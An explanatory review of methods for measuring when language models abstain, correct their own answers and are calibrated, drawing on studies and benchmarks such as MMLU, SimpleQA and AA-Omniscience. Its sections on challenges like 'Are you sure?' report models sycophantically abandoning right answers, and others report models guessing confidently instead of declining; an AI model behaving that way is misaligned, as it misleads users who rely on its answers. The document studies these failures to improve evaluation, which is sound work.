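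Kim and Jung repeated the main test on 340 MMLU questions from a range of subjects. GPT-5 mini declined only 53.5% of them, compared with 85.6% of the mathematics questions. MMLU questions start with four options, and only three remain in the test. If one of those three were right, a blind guess would have a 33% chance of success, which is above the 20% threshold. With the nine options that remain in the mathematics questions, the chance would be only 11%.

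The test also doesn't control for models that abstain too readily. Models had to answer when the right option was listed, so a model that abstained whenever it could would have scored 100% on the questions with the right option removed and lost nothing on the intact ones. A better test would mix intact and altered questions under the same prompt and also penalise unnecessary abstention.

### Training a model to decline

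*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, October 2026) compared two ways to improve abstention in Qwen3 14B, an open model. One method trained the model itself to choose between answering and declining. The other left the model unchanged and trained a separate *selector* to decide which of its answers to release. The questions had no answer options. A right answer earned 1 − t points and a wrong one lost t, where t was a threshold set to 65% or 85% in the main tests.

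The selector was a copy of Qwen with extra weights trained on 8,000 of the original model's answers to TriviaQA questions, each marked right or wrong. The baseline was a simpler filter that asked the original model whether its answer was true and calibrated the resulting probability. The table averages coverage and score over the two thresholds.

| Test questions | Method | Coverage | Accuracy on answered questions | Average score |
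|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Simple filter | 20.2% | 77.0% | 0.024 |
| TriviaQA | Trained selector | 30.9% | 85.5% | 0.042 |
| NQ-Open | Simple filter | 10.7% | 36.4% | −0.031 |
| NQ-Open | Trained selector | 9.5% | 57.0% | −0.012 |

On new TriviaQA questions, the selector released more answers and a larger share of them were right, so it had become better at choosing which answers to release. On NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, it still beat the simple filter but scored below zero, which is worse than declining everything. Its AUROC there was a decent 0.79. The main problem was that the calibration fitted on TriviaQA produced confidence estimates that were too high on NQ-Open. At the 65% threshold, only 54% of the released answers were right.

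Part of the shortfall on NQ-Open comes from the grading program, which required an answer to match a reference answer. A human review of 150 responses from both datasets found 40 right answers that the program had marked wrong. With these corrections, the selector scored −0.004 on NQ-Open, too close to zero to tell whether it was better or worse than always declining.

Training Qwen itself gave less consistent results. With only a prompt that stated the threshold, it answered 79.4% of the TriviaQA questions and got 42.9% of those wrong. Four versions of *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for responses that score well, reduced the share of questions it answered to between 27.5% and 46.3% and the error rate on those answers to between 22.1% and 31.0%. But the trained models all had average scores close to zero, so they did little better than a model that never answers. The differences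 between the versions varied too much across training runs to show which was best.

This kind of training compares several responses to the same question, which is a problem if the model never declines. A higher penalty threshold then lowers all the scores by the same amount, so the comparison between them stays the same and the model learns nothing about how heavily mistakes are penalized. The model has to decline at least sometimes before training can teach it when declining scores better than answering.

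In earlier experiments, Terven and colleagues tested the incentive argument of Kalai and colleagues more directly. They trained some models with a reward for right answers and nothing for either mistakes or abstention, as in ordinary benchmark scoring, and others with a penalty for mistakes. They then scored all the models with the penalty. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the models trained without a penalty scored below zero, and 0.13 to 0.45 points per question lower than those trained with one. Some advantage is expected when models are scored the way they were trained. Even so, the models trained with a penalty scored above zero in only one of the six combinations, Qwen3 14B on TriviaQA, so removing the reward for guessing was not enough to teach the others when to answer.

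## Testing whether a model corrects its own answers

A model that doubts an answer can try again instead of declining. To test how well it does this, a tester asks a question, records the first answer, asks the model to review it and records the second answer. Some testers request a neutral check, others challenge the answer with "Are you sure?", and others pass on advice from a supposed second model. The tester should request reviews of right answers as well as wrong ones, because outside a test nobody knows which answers are wrong.

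### The correction rate and the cave rate

The *correction rate*, c, is the share of wrong first answers that the model corrects, and the *cave rate*, k, is the share of right first answers that it changes to wrong ones. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) calls the cave rate the "misjudgment rate". *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) reports one minus the cave rate as the "Confidence Level", although it isn't a probability that the model assigns.

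If a share a of the first answers is right, the review repairs (1 − a)c of all answers and spoils ak of them. The net change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-a)c - ak$$

Setting this to zero gives the break-even accuracy:

$$a^* = \frac{c}{c+k}$$

The review raises accuracy only if the first accuracy is below the break-even value a*. With a correction rate of 30% and a cave rate of 10%, a* is 75%. A model that starts at 60% gains 6 percentage points, and one that starts at 90% loses 6. The second model loses accuracy because so few of its first answers are wrong that corrections add only 3 points, while caving removes 9.

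### What a second guess achieves

Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions twice, drawing the second answer independently instead of reviewing the first. It has a 90% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 40% chance on each of the other 40. The table shows the expected results.

| | 60 easier questions | 40 harder questions | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 54 | 16 | 70 |
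| First answer wrong | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Wrong, then right | 5.4 | 9.6 | 15 |
| Right, then wrong | 5.4 | 9.6 | 15 |

The model corrects 15 of its 30 wrong answers, a correction rate of 50%, and abandons 15 of its 70 right answers, a cave rate of 21%. A paper could report that the model repaired half of its mistakes, but its expected accuracy is still 70%. A high correction rate alone is therefore not evidence of self-correction. If the model's two answers to a question are independent and each has probability p of being right, then "wrong, then right" and "right, then wrong" both have probability (1 − p)p. This holds for every question, whatever the mix of easy and hard ones. To show self-correction, a test must find more repairs than losses, by a larger margin than chance would explain.

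*Certainty robustness* (2026) reports how three models responded when asked "Are you sure?" about their answers to 200 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 10 wrong answers and changed 9 right ones to wrong, as we would expect if it had drawn its second answers independently of its first. Gemini 3 Pro corrected 7 and spoiled 2, but a split at least this uneven would happen about 18% of the time if each of the nine changes were equally likely to go either way. GPT-5.2 fell from 133 right answers to 67, so it gave up at least 66 right answers, too many to explain by chance.

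### Feedback that gives away the answer

A guesser who knows nothing about the subject will find the right one of four options within three retries if it is told after each wrong choice, because it can eliminate that option. With m options and r retries, such a guesser corrects on average a share r/(m − 1) of its wrong first answers.

Some early reports of successful self-correction relied on the answer key to stop the review as soon as the model's answer was right. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated one such experiment in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% after up to two rounds of revision. When they replaced the model's revisions with random guesses among the remaining options, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 87.9%. Starting from GPT-4's initial accuracy of 82.0%,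 random guessing reached 91.0%, while GPT-4's own revisions reached only 85.5%. After four rounds, random guessing reached 100%.

Retrying only the wrong answers leaks information even if the model isn't told they are wrong, because it removes the risk of changing a right answer to a wrong one. In the 100-question example, redrawing only the 30 wrong answers would raise accuracy from 70% to 85%. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) had eight small models retry only the questions they had missed. Each model saw the right answer, wrote itself a hint that did not contain it, and tried again with the hint. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average. A model that can't explain its mistake when shown the right answer is unlikely to find the mistake without help.

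A user can also leak the answer by stating it, and a test that includes the right answer in its feedback mostly measures whether the model accepts a suggestion. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, studied 81 short-answer questions that Qwen2.5 7B had got wrong twice. Asking again up to the fifth turn corrected two of the answers and starting a new chat corrected none, but stating the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. Further retries did so little partly because Tran chose questions that the model had already failed to correct on one retry.

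### The case against self-correction in 2023

Huang and colleagues asked why a model that can correct itself doesn't give the right answer the first time. They removed the answer key and let the model decide whether to keep its answer. The model answered, critiqued its answer, and then answered again using the critique. The table shows accuracy on CommonsenseQA.

| Model | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
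|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

Accuracy fell much too far for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to be explained by independent redraws, which would leave expected accuracy unchanged, so something about the review made the answers worse. Huang and colleagues suggest that the distractors in CommonsenseQA often seem somewhat relevant, so asking the model to look for problems pushes it towards another option. The two GPT-4 models answered only 200 questions each, so a fall of 2.5 points is a net loss of five correct answers and could be due to chance. GPT-4 also fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on 200 school mathematics problems without answer options, which is harder to attribute to chance.

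The wording of the review request also affected the results, with GPT-4 Turbo scoring between 74.5% and 81.5% after one review across three different requests. An earlier version of GPT-3.5 almost always judged its first answer correct. The experiments are good evidence that these models could not reliably judge their own answers with these prompts, but weak evidence about models in general. Later results are mixed.

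### Room to reason

In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) tested four small open models in November 2026: three sizes of Qwen3, with their reasoning mode off, and OLMo 2 7B. Each model immediately answered questions from MMLU or ARC-Challenge with a letter. The user then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could reply freely up to a set limit, and Lee then read its final choice from the letter probabilities. The break-even column is calculated from the two rates.

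| Model and questions | Reply limit (tokens) | First accuracy | Correction rate | Cave rate | Net change (points) | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8% | 12.3% | 8.4% | −1.3 | 59% |
| Qwen3 4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0% | 43.2% | 13.6% | +5.7 | 76% |
| Qwen3 8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2% | 21.8% | 13.0% | −2.6 | 63% |
| Qwen3 8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5% | 43.1% | 12.6% | +3.8 | 77% |
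| Qwen3 4B, ARC | 96 | 85.9% | 21.3% | 3.6% | −0.1 | 86% |
| Qwen3 4B, ARC | 1,024 | 85.9% | 49.6% | 3.6% | +3.9 | 93% |
| OLMo 2 7B, ARC | 1,024 | 76.6% | 36.8% | 12.8% | −1.2 | 74% |

A limit of 96 tokens cut off many replies before the model had finished working through the question. With that limit, Qwen3 4B corrected about 42 out of 1,000 MMLU answers and changed about 55 from right to wrong, which is consistent with sampling a second answer of equal quality. With 1,024 tokens, it could finish 94% of its replies, and its correction rate more than tripled. It corrected about 147 answers out of 1,000 and changed about 90 from right to wrong. Sampling a second answer of equal quality would produce similar numbers of both changes, and a difference of 57 is far more than chance would explain.

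The second answers were better than the first, but the challenge may have had little to do with it. Qwen3 had to give its first letter without any reasoning, and could work the question out only in the long reply. It might have improved as much or more if the tester had let it reason before the first answer. Lee did not test this, or a long reply without a challenge. The results do show that a test with short replies can make a model look unable to correct itself when it has only run out of room.

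The break-even rule is arithmetic, so it must fit any results used to calculate its two rates, although Lee presents it as a prediction that the data confirm. The rule could fail only if the tester used the rates from one test to predict the result of another. For example, Qwen3 4B's rates on MMLU would predict a loss of 5.6 points on ARC, where its initial accuracy is higher. The model actually gained 3.9 points, because it abandoned correct answers much less often on those easier questions.

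More reasoning helps more on some kinds of questions than others. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models review their answers without any feedback. The clearest gains came on logic puzzles where the model has to make a formula true, because it can check a proposed solution by substituting it into the formula. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6% on these puzzles and changed no right answers to wrong ones. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, its score fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. A model can't check a fact about virology by substitution, because it can only draw on the same memory again.

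Stav and colleagues also report gains on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 13.5% to 20.0%, a statistically significant improvement. The published shares imply that it corrected 17% of its wrong answers and abandoned 63% of its right ones, which looks more like guessing than careful review. The exam is made up of questions that earlier models had failed, so the answer a model prefers is often a common mistake. If each question had five options, choosing at random would score 20%, so DeepSeek could have gained as much by replacing all its first answers with random ones.

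### The wording of the challenge

Lee used one mild challenge, and a different one could have given other results. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) averages results over 11 challenges, each tested on 1,000 MMLU questions, because more aggressive wording made the model abandon its answer more often. The challenges range from "Are you sure?" to a claim that research proves the answer incorrect.

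The wording of the user's challenge can also change which model looks most stable, so a ranking based on one type of challenge can be misleading. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, compared 11 recent commercial models on short moral questions, replaying otherwise identical conversations with and without the challenge. When the user confidently stated the opposite opinion, GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38.1 points more often than without the challenge, and Claude Haiku 4.5 13.1 points more often. When the user mildly disputed the answer without offering another, the increases were 4.7 points for GPT-5 mini and 21.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5.

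These moral questions had no answer key, so Huang and Zhang measured how often models changed their answers, not how often they were wrong. Their control is just as useful for questions with right answers, because it separates the effect of the challenge from changes that would have happened anyway. They also replayed conversations starting from answers that a model rarely gave. A confident opposing opinion then made nine of the ten models 33 to 77 percentage points more likely to return to their usual answer. Models that seem to give in to the user may therefore often be returning to the answer they already preferred.

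### Seeing the earlier answer

Two independent draws poorly describe a model's first and second answers when it can see the first. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, using two-option questions about the latitude of cities. In the second turn, they either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". They also either showed it the answer of a second, fictitious model, along with that model's supposed accuracy, or hid that answer.

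With no advice, GPT-4o changed 35.2% of its answers when they were hidden from it and only 0.7% when they were shown. The first figure is surprisingly high, because two independent draws at GPT-4o's 77.9% accuracy would differ on at most 34% of two-option questions (2 × 0.779 × 0.221), even if all the questions were equally hard. Some of the changes probably came from the different wording of the second prompt, so a tester who wants a redraw baseline should measure it with the prompt used in the test.

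Seeing its first answer also made Google's Gemma 3 12B more confident, although it had received no new information. Its average confidence in that answer rose by 21 percentage points when the answer was visible, but hardly changed when it was hidden. A model could therefore go from well calibrated to badly overconfident just by rereading its own answer, which is a serious problem for anyone who measures confidence after a review.

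Simple copying doesn't explain why Gemma tends to keep an answer it can see. In a task about even and odd numbers, Kumaran and colleagues replaced Gemma's right answer with a wrong one, and Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers. When they labelled the visible answer as another model's, Gemma changed it about as often as when no answer was visible (33.2% against 31.3%). So Gemma's tendency to keep an answer seems to depend on the answer being labelled as its own.

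Gemma gave too much weight to contrary advice. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as the laws of probability would justify. In one condition, the adviser was right only 50% of the time, which is chance on a two-option question, so Gemma should have ignored it. Instead, Gemma usually switched to the adviser's option if its initial confidence had been below 77%. Showing Gemma its first answer cut how often it changed that answer after contrary advice from 85.0% to 39.2% on average. This made little difference for GPT-4o, which still changed its answer 83.8% of the time.

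Some of those changes were sensible, because the advisers' stated accuracy was as high as 100%. A high rate of change is a fault only when the advice doesn't justify it. "Are you sure?" from an anonymous user contains almost no information, so a model that changes many right answers in response is making the same kind of mistake as Gemma.

### Does confidence predict a successful correction?

A clinic could ask its chatbot to review only its low-confidence answers, but the chatbot might recognise a mistake and still fail to correct it. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, April 2026) tested error detection and correction separately. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions without answer options and stated its confidence. It then judged whether each answer was correct and gave a second answer.

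Gemma approved 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its stated confidence predicted these judgements well, with an AUROC of 0.80. But among the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, stated confidence barely predicted whether the new answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.524. About a third of the new answers were right, whether or not Gemma had recognised the mistake. Low confidence therefore helped show which answers needed changing, but not which ones Gemma could correct.

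A probe of Gemma's internal activity did somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.614. Its AUROC was 0.86 on MNLI, a test with three possible labels, but there it may have mostly detected a leaning towards the label "neutral". Kumaran and colleagues analysed only the questions whose right label was "neutral", so a correction succeeded exactly when the model switched to that label.

Gemma's accuracy on the trivia questions rose from 75.5% on its first answers to 79.2% on its second. Random sampling can't explain the gain because Gemma always output its most probable token. But the second answers often included reasoning, which the first prompt ruled out, so reasoning may explain part of the gain, as in Lee's experiment.

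Lee's results also show how good a confidence signal has to be before it can guide revisions. When Qwen3 4B had no room to reason, steering reduced its cave rate from 6.1% to zero, but also reduced its correction rate from 13.8% to 1.5%, so accuracy stayed the same. A test that counted only caving would have missed the lost corrections. Lee then tried to make the model firmer only where its first answer was probably right, using classifiers with AUROCs of up to 0.81 to choose those answers. Accuracy rose by at most 0.4 points, whereas choosing with the answer key would have raised it by 6.9 points.

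Confidence also predicted which right answers Qwen3 4B would abandon after a challenge, with an AUROC of 0.80 when the model could write long replies. But it abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it had given at least 90% confidence. Drawing a new letter from the same probabilities would change at most 10% of those answers, and probably far fewer, since many of the probabilities are likely close to 100%.

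### What a gain in accuracy shows about calibration

A model can be well calibrated before a review and still improve after it. Suppose it gives option A 60% and option B 40% on each of 100 questions, and these probabilities are perfectly calibrated. It picks A every time and gets 60 right. If it switched to B every time without any new information, it would get 40 right.

Now suppose the model works through the questions and then assigns 90% probability to A on 60 of them and 85% to B on the other 40. If these new probabilities are also calibrated, it gets 54 + 34 = 88 right. Its correction rate is 85%, its cave rate is 10%, and its confidence is perfectly calibrated before and after the review. The review helps because reasoning gives the model information that its first answers did not use.

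Conversely, a model can keep every answer while its calibration gets worse, as happened with Gemma when it was shown its own choices. Testers therefore have to measure confidence again after the review, because they can't infer it from the change in accuracy. The result also depends on how they measure confidence. When Tran compared measures on the same conversations with Qwen2.5 7B, one further message from the user lowered the calibration error for stated confidence, raised it for the probability of the answer's tokens, and left it about the same for the model's true-or-false judgement.

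## What the multiple-choice format does to the numbers

Nearly all the results so far come from questions with a list of possible answers, which people rarely supply when they ask a chatbot something. The list can change a model's accuracy and confidence even though its knowledge stays the same.

### Confidence relative to the list

One SimpleQA question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The correct answer is Michio Sugeno, but *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) gives the example of a leading model that answered "Geoffrey Hinton" with 93% confidence.

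Suppose another model, asked the same question without options, gives Hinton a probability of 40% and Sugeno 10%, and spreads the other 50% over dozens of names. A tester then lists Sugeno with three people to whom the model gives 1% each. When the four probabilities are rescaled to add up to 100%, Sugeno's is 10/13, or 77%. If Hinton replaces one of the other three, Hinton's probability is 40/52, which is also 77%. Changing one option therefore moves the model from 77% confidence in Sugeno, the right answer, to 77% confidence in Hinton, a wrong one.

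Both figures could be reasonable, because a list of options normally implies that one of them is right, and the model should use that information. But 77% is then its confidence that Sugeno is the best of these four names, and would be far too high a confidence in Sugeno if the question were asked without a list.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič et al., 2026), a study of 685,000 responses, makes the same point about rescaled letter probabilities. Asking about each option separately avoids the problem, because the model can then reject all four.

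The options can also give the answer away. Test writers sometimes make the right option longer or more carefully worded than the wrong ones. A tester can check for such clues by deleting the question and showing the model only the options. If the model gets 40% right on a four-option test, where random guessing would average 25%, the options contain clues, and a score of 40% on the full test would be no evidence of knowledge.

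The 50 unknowable questions in ConfidenceBench come close to this check, because the models had no way to learn the answers. The stronger models still scored well above the 25% expected from blind guessing, while the human volunteer got 28%. ffrench-Constant and colleagues write that rejecting the wrong options takes real knowledge or computation, but the models' scores suggest that some answers were guessable.

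This evidence is weaker than it looks because a blind guesser's score on 50 questions has a standard error of 6 percentage points. Models trained on similar text will also tend to make similar guesses, so high scores from several models may be little stronger as evidence than a high score from one.

If the clues are real, the author may have put the right answer under B or C more often than under A or D, which shuffling the options would fix. Or the models may have used general knowledge, such as which colours are common for kiosks in Madrid.

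### Option order and letter preferences

A model may prefer an option because of its letter or its place in the list. Suppose that without this preference, a model would assign a probability of 45% to 76 in the counting question, 35% to 75, and 10% each to 22 and 23. Suppose also that listing an option as A doubles its weight before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 100%.

| Option listed as A | Probability of 75 | Probability of 76 |
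|---|---|---|
| 75 | 52% | 33% |
| 76 | 24% | 62% |
| 22 | 32% | 41% |
| 23 | 32% | 41% |
| Average | 35% | 44% |

The model gets the question wrong when 75 comes first and right in the other three orders, with confidence ranging from 41% to 62%. Averaging each option's probability over the four orders nearly recovers the original 35% and 45%. The tester can get these orders by rotating the list, so that every option appears once under each letter. Trying every possible order would take 24 prompts.

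However, the average combines four responses, and a user who asks once gets only one. To measure the calibration of single responses, a tester should shuffle the options for each question and score each response without averaging. Any preference for particular letters then counts against the model, as it would in use.

In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) propose a correction that needs less computation. They average the logarithm of the probability the model gives each letter over about 100 questions on which each letter is right equally often. On new questions, they subtract each letter's average from its log-probability. In the example, A's average would be about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) higher than the others, and subtracting the averages would restore the original probabilities.

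In tests on 12 open models, correcting for letter preferences raised accuracy mainly on questions with two or three possible answers. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a set of yes-or-no reading questions rose from 59.0% to 87.9%, because the uncorrected model strongly favoured one of the two answers. On four groups of MMLU subjects, the correction changed the accuracy of this model and its instruction-tuned version by between −0.7 and +0.3 points. Letter preferences were already smaller there. In the worst MMLU group, science and mathematics, about 15% of the model's answers would have had to move to another letter to make all the letters equally common, compared with 41% on the reading questions.

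So letter preference probably lowers these models' accuracy on MMLU only slightly. It may still distort their confidence, but Bhatt and Ivanova measured only accuracy and the balance of letters. Their corrections rarely worked outside the setting in which they fitted them. A correction from another model kept at least 80% of the benefit in only 10% of cases, and on average it made the letter preference slightly worse. Corrections from another prompt met the same 80% threshold in 10% of cases, and those from another dataset in 22%. A tester therefore has to fit a new correction for every combination of model, prompt and dataset, using questions that are not in the final test.

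Even a model that chooses each letter exactly 25% of the time could change many of its answers when the options move. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, checks for this with AA-Symmetry, a set of 120 questions with 440 variations. The variations reorder the options, swap the labels or negate a yes-or-no question. The results it published in November are for *decision models*, which choose from a fixed set of options and give a probability for each. Clef kept the same answer across the variations on 67% of questions, GLiDE v1.2 on 88%, Drex Max v1.1 on 91% and Mammoth 27B on 99%.

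Mammoth's 99% is less impressive than it seems because it often chose "I don't know", which is easy to repeat. The benchmark's score also depends on confidence. Under Artificial Analysis's current definition, a model scores 80 out of 100 on a four-option question if it keeps its answer while its confidence moves between 70% and 85%, and zero if its answer changes.

### Wrong answer keys

If the answer key is wrong on 6% of the questions, a model that answers every question correctly with 100% confidence will score 94% and look overconfident by 6 percentage points.

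The effect is smaller at lower confidence. If a share e of the keys is wrong, and a wrong key is equally likely to be any of the three other options, a perfectly calibrated model with confidence q will appear overconfident by

$$\text{gap} = \frac{e(4q-1)}{3}$$

If 6% of the answer keys are wrong, a calibrated model's measured accuracy on four-option questions falls below its confidence by 6 points at 100% confidence, 2 points at 50% and zero at 25%. Key errors therefore distort results most for strong models, which give most of their answers with high confidence. A tester who recalibrates a model by fitting a temperature to these questions will lower its confidence to match the faulty keys and make it underconfident in use.

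*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2025) reports that MMLU has many faulty questions. Fourteen experts checked 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects and found errors in more than 9% of those questions. Gema and colleagues adjusted for the different sizes of the subjects and estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. They call the checked set MMLU-Redux.

The worst subject was virology, where 57% of the questions had errors and about a third had the wrong key. For a question about the best way to prevent future outbreaks of Ebola, the keyed answer is to send EU and US army teams to West Africa. Many of the wrong keys are for simple questions, such as what to call a virus that spreads globally, so they probably come from mistakes in copying the source. A model that answered every virology question correctly and with full confidence could look more than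 30 points overconfident.

The 6.49% figure is the wrong number for the formula because it covers every kind of fault. Some questions are unclear, such as one in econometrics that refers to a missing "equation 16". Others have two right options or none. A model may still choose the expected answer to a badly written question, so the effect on a perfect model is probably smaller than 6.5 points. The experts' judgements are also uncertain. Agreement among three annotators on virology was 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give.

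Gema and colleagues also report that removing the faulty questions changes the ranking of models. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to first in virology, but only 43 virology questions were free of errors, so a model's rank there depends heavily on chance. Their figures for GPT-4 on human sexuality can't be right. They report that its score fell from 91% on all 100 questions to 43% on the error-free ones, which is possible only if at most 15 questions were free of errors, and the paper's own counts show far more.

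More worryingly, models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones in professional law and formal logic. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the questions. If so, a model can get full marks for being confident in a false answer.

The obvious remedy is to use only the questions that passed the check. For other benchmarks, the tester can find many errors with little work by rechecking the questions on which strong models confidently disagree with the key. Rechecking only those questions favours the models, because it misses wrong keys that the models agree with, so the tester should also check a random sample of the answers marked right.

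### The same questions with and without options

Even if the answer key has no errors and the model favors no letter, a multiple-choice test shows only how well the model is calibrated when it has answers to choose from. Chhikara tested whether that calibration carries over to open-ended questions by giving nine models the same factual questions in two forms. In one, the model wrote its own answer and stated its confidence. In the other, it chose from the right answer and three wrong answers written by GPT-4o mini. The table gives results for the easiest dataset (TriviaQA), the hardest (SimpleQA), and one in between (FaVIQ).

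| Dataset | Model | Accuracy, open | Accuracy, options | ECE, open | ECE, options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 35.1% | 73.4% | 0.450 | 0.037 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o mini | 8.5% | 47.4% | 0.750 | 0.320 |
| SimpleQA | Llama 3 70B | 12.7% | 55.8% | 0.760 | 0.239 |
| FaVIQ | GPT-4o | 56.2% | 81.4% | 0.315 | 0.036 |
| TriviaQA | GPT-4o | 89.7% | 95.6% | 0.071 | 0.083 |
| TriviaQA | GPT-4 Turbo | 90.4% | 95.4% | 0.025 | 0.048 |

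On SimpleQA, GPT-4o looked well calibrated when it was given answer options, with an ECE of 0.037, but it was about 45 points overconfident when it answered the same questions in its own words. A tester who saw only the multiple-choice result would miss this overconfidence.

The answer options that Chhikara presents as a way to reduce overconfidence seem to work mainly by making the questions easier. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE. On SimpleQA, that is about 80% without options and 77% with them for GPT-4o, 83% and 79% for GPT-4o mini, and 89% and 80% for Llama 3 70B. Confidence fell by 3 to 9 points, while accuracy rose by 38 to 43. The models mostly kept reporting about 80%, which was closer to their actual accuracy when they had options. This explanation is simpler than Chhikara's analogy with psychological research in which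 people became less overconfident after considering alternative answers.

This also explains why options slightly worsened the ECE of the two strongest models on TriviaQA. Chhikara suggests that the options inflated the models' confidence. But GPT-4o was right 95.6% of the time, so overconfidence could account for at most 4.4 points of its 8.3-point ECE, and the rest must be underconfidence. The options raised accuracy towards the model's usual confidence on hard questions, but seem to have raised it past that level on easy ones.

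Guessing explains only part of GPT-4o's gain on SimpleQA. If it had guessed blindly on every question it missed in the open form, it would have scored about 51% with options, but it scored 73%. It must have recognised many answers that it could not produce, or ruled out some distractors. Recognising an answer is a kind of knowledge, but it doesn't help a user who asks a question without supplying the answer.

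Giving the models answer options also nearly stopped them from declining to answer. GPT-4o gave no real answer to 7.9% of the SimpleQA questions in their open form and to 0.02% of the same questions with options. For Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, the share fell from 33.3% to 1.8%.

### Calibration in open answers since then

These models were from 2024 and early 2025, but newer ones are also badly calibrated on open questions. Wang and colleagues argue that the usual calibration measures don't suit such questions. They asked five commercial models each question 50 times and used one of the five, GPT-5.4, to group the answers by meaning, so that "76" and "seventy-six" counted as one answer. They took the share of a model's responses in the largest group as its confidence.

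Picking the most common answer and measuring its share on the same responses tends to overstate that share. If a model gives two answers equally often in the long run, one of them will still lead by chance in a sample of 25 responses, with an average share of about 58%. Wang and colleagues avoid this by choosing the answer from half of the responses and measuring its share in the other half, where it would average 50% in this example. The table gives their results on SimpleQA.

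| Model | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 0.377 | 0.172 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 0.203 | 0.345 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 0.515 | 0.179 |
| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 0.602 | 0.512 |
| Grok 4.20 | 22.9% | 0.606 | 0.349 |

Agreement was better calibrated than stated confidence in 12 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. The comparison slightly favors agreement, because Wang and colleagues counted every response without a readable number as 100% confident. Agreement was still not well calibrated, with an ECE of at least 0.17 in every combination. Splitting the responses in two helped only a little, because the models often repeated the same wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.6's responses on SimpleQA agreed about 83% of the time, but only 48% of its answers were right.

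The same Claude model had an ECE of 0.069 on ConfidenceBench. We can't attribute the whole difference to the format, because the questions differ too. Chhikara's design is better for measuring the effect of the format and would be worth repeating with current models.

Long answers add another problem, because some methods calculate the confidence of the whole answer by multiplying the confidence of every token. If each token in a 500-token answer has a confidence of 99%, the product is less than 1%, however good the answer is. Müller and colleagues found that one such method gave values near zero on long responses. Asking the model whether its answer was true failed in the opposite way, because several models put nearly all their probability on "True". Agreement, the one method that worked on long answers, also did well on three sets of arithmetic problems without options. That is encouraging,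 but numerical answers are much easier to compare than paragraphs.

Rewriting a multiple-choice benchmark as open questions isn't always possible. As Müller and colleagues point out, many items make sense only with their options, such as those a test-taker solves by elimination. Dropping those items changes the set of questions, so the comparison no longer isolates the effect of format.

### Current models that guess or decline

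Another way to test open answers is to count how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that, when the benchmark came out, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. In October 2026, the firm replaced the saturated questions and revised faulty ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so the old scores are not comparable with the new ones.

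The benchmark's main measure of guessing is the *hallucination rate*. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current results page, defines it as

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partial} + \text{declined}}$$

The rate varies widely among the leading models. It is 4% for both Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. So when Astra doesn't give the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one, while the two Gemini models almost always decline or answer only in part.

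A model can have a high hallucination rate even when most of its answers are right. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, is 67, so it must get about 12% of all questions wrong. That is 12 of the 21 questions in every hundred that it doesn't get right, which implies a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%, but a model can achieve that by declining nearly every question.

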